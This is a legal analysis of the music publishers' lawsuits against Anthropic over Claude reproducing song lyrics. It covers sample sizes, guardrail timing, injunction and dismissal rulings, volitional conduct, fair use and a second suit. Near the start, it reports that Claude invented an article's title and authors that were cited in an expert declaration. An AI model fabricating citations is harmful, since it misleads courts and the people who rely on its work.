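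The parties disagreed about the size of the sample. They expected about 6 relevant records per 100,000, but Anthropic proposed a 25% margin of error and the publishers wanted 5%. Van Keulen chose about 11.3%. She also struck a paragraph from the declaration of Anthropic's sampling expert because it cited an article with a title and authors that Claude had invented. She said the error made the declaration less credible.

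The usual formula for the size of such a sample is *n* = *z*²(1 − *p*) / (*pe*²), where *p* is the expected share of relevant records (0.00006), *e* is the margin of error (0.113), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 5 million, the number she ordered. A sample of that size should contain about 300 relevant records, give or take 34.

The expected share of 6 in 100,000 supports Anthropic's argument that requests for lyrics are a tiny part of what people do with Claude. But Kaplan estimated that users had millions of conversations with Claude every day, so even that share could mean 60 requests for every million conversations.

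The sample cannot show whether Anthropic has complied with the agreement. Its records run from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024, so even the newest are nine months older than the agreement.

### Whether the guardrails came before the lawsuit

In their summary judgment motion, the publishers argue that Anthropic added guardrails only after the lawsuit, and one heading refers to Anthropic's "after-the-fact adoption" of them (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic says it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

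The publishers' position is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument. In 2025, they argued that Anthropic must have known users were getting lyrics from Claude, because it had developed guardrails to stop this. Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025) reports that Judge Lee gave weight to their assertion that those guardrails predated the lawsuit.

Kaplan's declaration also describes an exchange from 3 October 2023, fifteen days before the publishers sued. A user apparently associated with the publishers asked for the lyrics of "Chasing After You" by Maren Morris and Ryan Hurd. Claude replied that it could not provide full lyrics "due to copyright restrictions" and gave a short summary instead. One refusal does not establish Kaplan's broader claim that the early guardrails were "largely effective". The publishers' results for all 500 songs in 2023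 are evidence against that claim, unless they needed a great many attempts.

Each side is most likely describing a different part of the system. Anthropic was probably training Claude to refuse some requests before October 2023, but the filters for the 500 listed songs almost certainly came later, because the publishers attached the list to their complaint.

Half of the 5 million records date from the four weeks up to the day the publishers sued, and half from the five months afterwards. Comparing how often Claude refused requests for lyrics in each period, after removing the publishers' own test prompts, could help settle how much changed. Van Keulen allowed Anthropic to designate the records as confidential, partly to protect its users' privacy.

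## What the agreement left undecided and how the guardrails were argued over afterwards

### The request about training

The agreement left undecided one part of the publishers' injunction motion, which asked Judge Lee to bar Anthropic from using "copies of lyrics to compositions owned or controlled by Publishers" to train future models (quoted in Music Business Worldwide). She denied the request on 25 March 2025 because it did not make clear which songs it covered and the publishers had not shown irreparable harm.

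According to Loeb & Loeb, the injunction the publishers sought would have covered hundreds of thousands of works, including future acquisitions, and Anthropic had no clear way to find out which ones. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025) quotes Judge Lee calling the scope "elusive and poorly defined", and MLex's *Anthropic defeats US preliminary injunction motion from music publishers* (2025) quotes her saying that the undefined relief "casts a long shadow" over the request. The guardrail agreement avoided this problem by taking an existing system as its baseline. A ban on training would have required Anthropic to identify and remove each song. Anthropic argued that this would be complicated because lyrics are all over the internet, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*.

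The publishers claimed harm to their reputation and to their licensing business. Judge Lee gave the reputational harm little weight because the agreement had largely dealt with it. The publishers could not point to a lost licensing deal or to worse terms from an existing customer, and she found their fears about the new market for AI training licences speculative. Because she found no irreparable harm, she did not address whether the publishers were likely to win or whether the training was fair use.

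The agreement therefore weakened the publishers' case for the rest of the injunction, but it probably did not decide the outcome. Without it, the judge would still have faced a request of unknown size with no evidence of lost deals. Harm from Claude reciting lyrics is also a better reason to restrict its outputs than to restrict its training.

After the ruling, the publishers said they "remain very confident in our case against Anthropic more broadly", while Anthropic welcomed the defeat of a "disruptive and amorphous request", Claims Journal (2025) reported. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel titled its analysis *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims Involving GenAI*. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one badly defined request, especially since Anthropic was already under a court order about outputs in the same case.

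### Guardrails as evidence of knowledge

The next day, Judge Lee dismissed three of the publishers' four claims: contributory infringement, vicarious infringement and the removal of copyright management information. The remaining claim, direct infringement, was the core of the case, and Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) is therefore right only if "most" refers to the number of claims.

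The publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask Claude for lyrics, which was not enough to show that any third party had infringed. At the hearing, they appeared to acknowledge that they or their investigators had typed at least some of the prompts in their examples. Judge Lee did not decide whether an investigator's prompt could count as third-party infringement. She gave the publishers 30 days to amend their complaint, and they did so on 25 April 2025.

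In the new complaint, the publishers used Anthropic's guardrails against it. A contributory infringer has to know about the infringement. An online service can be liable if it knows that specific infringing material is available and could take simple measures against it, but continues to provide access. The publishers made four allegations to establish that knowledge:

- Anthropic had adopted its early guardrails after detecting specific cases of infringement.
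- It had collected prompts and outputs containing lyrics in order to improve the guardrails.
- It received a notice whenever a request for lyrics triggered a guardrail.
- It had studied how users tried to get round the guardrails and when they succeeded.

Judge Lee accepted this theory on 6 October 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she held that the allegations made it plausible that Anthropic knew of specific infringements by users, so she did not need to reach the publishers' four other arguments about knowledge. Anthropic said the allegations were "not true", but a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. She noted that Anthropic could contest them later.

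The agreement's no-admission clause did not prevent the publishers from basing arguments on the guardrails themselves, including those Anthropic had before the lawsuit, because these arguments did not rely on Anthropic's promise to keep the guardrails.

This theory could discourage companies from monitoring their models, since a company that checks for infringing outputs gains knowledge that a less careful company lacks. But deliberately avoiding that knowledge can also lead to liability, and a company that blocks lyrics once it finds them can say that it took the simple measures the law expects.

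The vicarious claim survived too. For that motion, Anthropic disputed only whether it had a direct financial interest in the infringement, not whether it had the right and ability to supervise users' conduct. Judge Lee found it enough that Anthropic allegedly "is paid every time" a user requests lyrics and again when Claude supplies them. She also revived the claim about copyright management information, based on allegations that Anthropic had chosen a text-extraction tool because it was better at removing material such as copyright notices.

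### The publishers try to drop the secondary claims

The publishers' March 2026 motion for summary judgment left out their secondary claims, which were for contributory and vicarious infringement. According to PayAuthors, they dropped those claims the night before Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April. Anthropic asked Judge Lee to enter judgment for it on the dropped claims. Such a judgment would normally prevent the publishers from bringing them again, which a plaintiff can sometimes do after withdrawing a claim.

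Judge Lee paused the whole case for 90 days on her own initiative, partly because of the attempt to drop the claims and partly to coordinate the case with two newer lawsuits against Anthropic. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026) reports that the pause moved the summary judgment hearing from 15 July to 21 October. It is not clear whether she eventually allowed the withdrawal or gave Anthropic the judgment it wanted, but PayAuthors still listed Anthropic's motion as undecided on 24 October.

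The publishers may have changed course because the secondary claims fitted badly with their main argument. Those claims treat the user as the direct infringer, while the publishers wanted the judge to find that Anthropic makes the copies. The law allows a plaintiff to argue both in the alternative, but Anthropic could have quoted one argument against the other. Dropping the secondary claims also meant the publishers no longer had to prove that actual users had infringed, or that Anthropic knew about it.

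### Who makes the copy

Direct infringement requires "volitional conduct", which roughly means that the defendant itself caused the copying. The owner of a self-service photocopier does not usually infringe when a customer copies a book on it. Anthropic says that the person who types a prompt likewise causes any copying in Claude's output. Anthropic (2024) had already argued this in Tennessee.

Concord Music Group and the other publishers replied in their March 2026 motion that Anthropic selected the text it trained Claude on, stored it, and built the system that sends lyrics to users. They cited earlier rulings that a company can act volitionally by controlling the copying or selecting the material, even if a computer carries out every step. They said that blaming users would punish those users for infringements "they never requested and could not control".

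By August, the guardrails had become part of this argument. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers argue that Anthropic controls Claude's output through its guardrails and therefore acts with volition.

The guardrails are some evidence of control, but the ability to stop an infringement is normally part of *vicarious* liability, the claim the publishers had just tried to drop. If that ability were enough for direct infringement, a video site that screens uploads could become the direct infringer of every clip its filter missed. The publishers can answer that Anthropic, besides screening, trains Claude to refuse certain requests, which shapes what Claude writes in a way that a video site does not shape its users' uploads.

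Federal rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using precautions taken after a harm to prove that the defendant was at fault, but they allow such evidence to prove control if the defendant disputes it. That exception could help the publishers, who say that Anthropic added its copyright guardrails only after they sued.

Anthropic's account of who makes the copy is most convincing when a user asks for the words of a particular song, although Anthropic still put that song into the training data. It is much less convincing when a user asks for a new song and gets existing lyrics, because that user did not choose the song or ask for a copy.

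The answer also affects how far the publishers can rely on their own tests. Anthropic points out that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs they complain about. If the person who prompts makes the copy, those agents copied the lyrics with the publishers' permission, which is not infringement. If Anthropic makes the copy, it hardly matters who prompted it. The publishers cite rulings that a defendant is liable for supplying a work to a plaintiff's investigator without permission.

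### Why lyrics in the outputs matter to fair use

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by book authors, is the closest precedent. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the same federal court ruled that training Claude on books was fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup described software in the public version of Claude that filtered prompts and outputs. In their March motion, the publishers quote his statement that "this would be a different case" if users had received exact copies or infringing imitations. That same month, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but he thought it would be easier to find harm to the market for books if a model could regurgitate them.

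The publishers say theirs is that different case, because Claude gave them the lyrics of all 499 works they are suing over. Judge Lee does not have to follow either ruling, since one district judge's decision does not bind another.

Infringing outputs can affect the fair use analysis of both the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. On the question of purpose, the publishers say Anthropic's records show that it trained Claude on lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for them. A copy made to supply the same lyrics has much the same purpose as the original. Anthropic replies that it was collecting essentially all the public text on the web and that lyrics were a tiny fraction of it. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic also argues that reproducing lyrics cannot have been the purpose of the training, because lyrics are free online and Claude has guardrails against outputting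 them.

A filter added after the publishers sued is weak evidence of why Anthropic copied lyrics before the lawsuit. It would be better evidence if Anthropic had already trained Claude to refuse requests for lyrics by then. The publishers also cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* for the rule that purpose depends on what a defendant did with a work and not merely on what it intended. That rule limits the value of the guardrails as proof of good intentions, but it equally limits the value of the internal records the publishers rely on.

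The parties also disagree about whether to consider training and outputs together. Anthropic says the publishers are treating two separate uses as one, contrary to *Warhol*, which requires a court to examine the specific use in dispute. On that view, a court could find the training fair even if some outputs infringed. The publishers treat the outputs as the reason for the training. Alsup's remark that infringing outputs would change the case gives them some support, because he made it while discussing fair use in training.

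They also quote testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because that is against the law. The testimony makes it harder for Anthropic to defend outputting verbatim lyrics as fair use, but it does not contradict Anthropic's position on training and is consistent with having guardrails.

As for the market, the publishers claim three kinds of harm, and the guardrails bear mainly on one of them:

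| Harm the publishers claim | How it would arise | What working guardrails would change |
|---|---|---|
| Lost lyric licences | Users get lyrics from Claude instead of from licensed websites and music services | They would prevent most of this harm |
| Dilution | Songs with new AI-written lyrics compete for listeners and streaming royalties | Very little, because the new lyrics need not copy any existing song |
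| Lost training licences | AI companies train on lyrics without paying | Nothing, because the copying happens before any output |

Anthropic answers the claim about lost lyric licences with an expert analysis that found Claude had not reduced interest in online lyrics. On dilution, Anthropic quotes Universal, which told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". The publishers respond that the legal test is whether the market would suffer if conduct like Anthropic's became widespread, so they don't have to show that they have already suffered a large loss. That is a fair reading of the test, but Universal's statement is still awkward for them, because AI-written songs were already on streaming services when Universal made it. Anthropic also denies that the publishers are entitled to claim a market in training licences. The publishers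 say they have already licensed works for training to companies including Udio and Klay Vision.

### The hearings of October 2026

Judge Lee heard the summary judgment motions on 21 October. She appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics was fair use, and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also asked how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case.

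Nine days later, at a hearing scheduled for the remaining expert witness motions, she was less sympathetic to Anthropic. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called its fair use arguments "slippery" and was frustrated not to get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. Remarks at a hearing are a poor guide to a ruling, and hers did not consistently favor either side.

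The categories matter because the publishers complain about several different kinds of output. Claude may recite a song on request, insert existing lyrics into something else, distort or combine existing songs, or write new lyrics that compete with the work of human songwriters. Verbatim copies are the hardest for Anthropic to defend. New lyrics that copy nothing from an existing song may not infringe, even if they are relevant to market harm.

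A ruling on mash-ups could also change how the guardrail agreement works. The parties defined guardrails as measures against "infringing outputs", so if Judge Lee finds that some mash-ups are fair use, Anthropic could argue that it has no duty to block them. The publishers could still point to the reporting procedure, which expressly covers derivative works. Judge Lee had apparently not ruled on the motions by early December 2026.

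### The second lawsuit

The publishers learned from the *Bartz* litigation that Anthropic had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. In August 2025, they asked to add claims about this to their existing lawsuit. The court refused on 8 October, two days after Judge Lee revived their secondary claims, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). The publishers filed a separate lawsuit on 28 January 2026, seeking $3 billion for what they called newly discovered infringement of sheet music and songbooks, Law360 reported. It covers more than 20,000 songs and names Amodei and another co-founder, Benjamin Mann, as defendants alongside Anthropic.

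The guardrail agreement is an order in the first case only. It does not settle or limit any claim in the second case or address how Anthropic obtained songbooks. But it protects many of the songs in the second case, because the publishers can report lyrics from any composition they own or control. If Claude recited a song that appears only in the second lawsuit, a publisher that had signed the agreement could send Anthropic a notice and, if necessary, ask Judge Lee to enforce the agreement in the first case. The second lawsuit would not extend that right to report beyond the end of the first case. BMG, which filed its own lawsuit against Anthropic in March 2026, did not sign the agreement and so has no rights under it.

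The second lawsuit also includes a claim about outputs. The publishers alleged that Claude "still" produces their lyrics. On 3 August 2026, Anthropic moved to dismiss that claim and the one about copyright management information, saying the publishers had sued over about 21,000 works without giving "even a single example of any allegedly infringing output", Music Business Worldwide reported. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) describes Amodei's separate motion to dismiss the claim that he had personally infringed by torrenting.

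On 4 November, Judge Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The victory was probably smaller than the headline suggests, because Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss the claims that it torrented lyrics and trained Claude on them, and Amodei had not challenged the claim that he contributed to infringement by others.

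The publishers had good reason to include a recent guardrail failure if they had one, so the lack of an example gives Anthropic some support for saying that its guardrails now work. It is not strong evidence, because the publishers may have wanted to keep their tests private, as they did in the first case. If they add recent outputs to an amended complaint, those outputs could support both the new claim for damages and a notice under the 2025 agreement.
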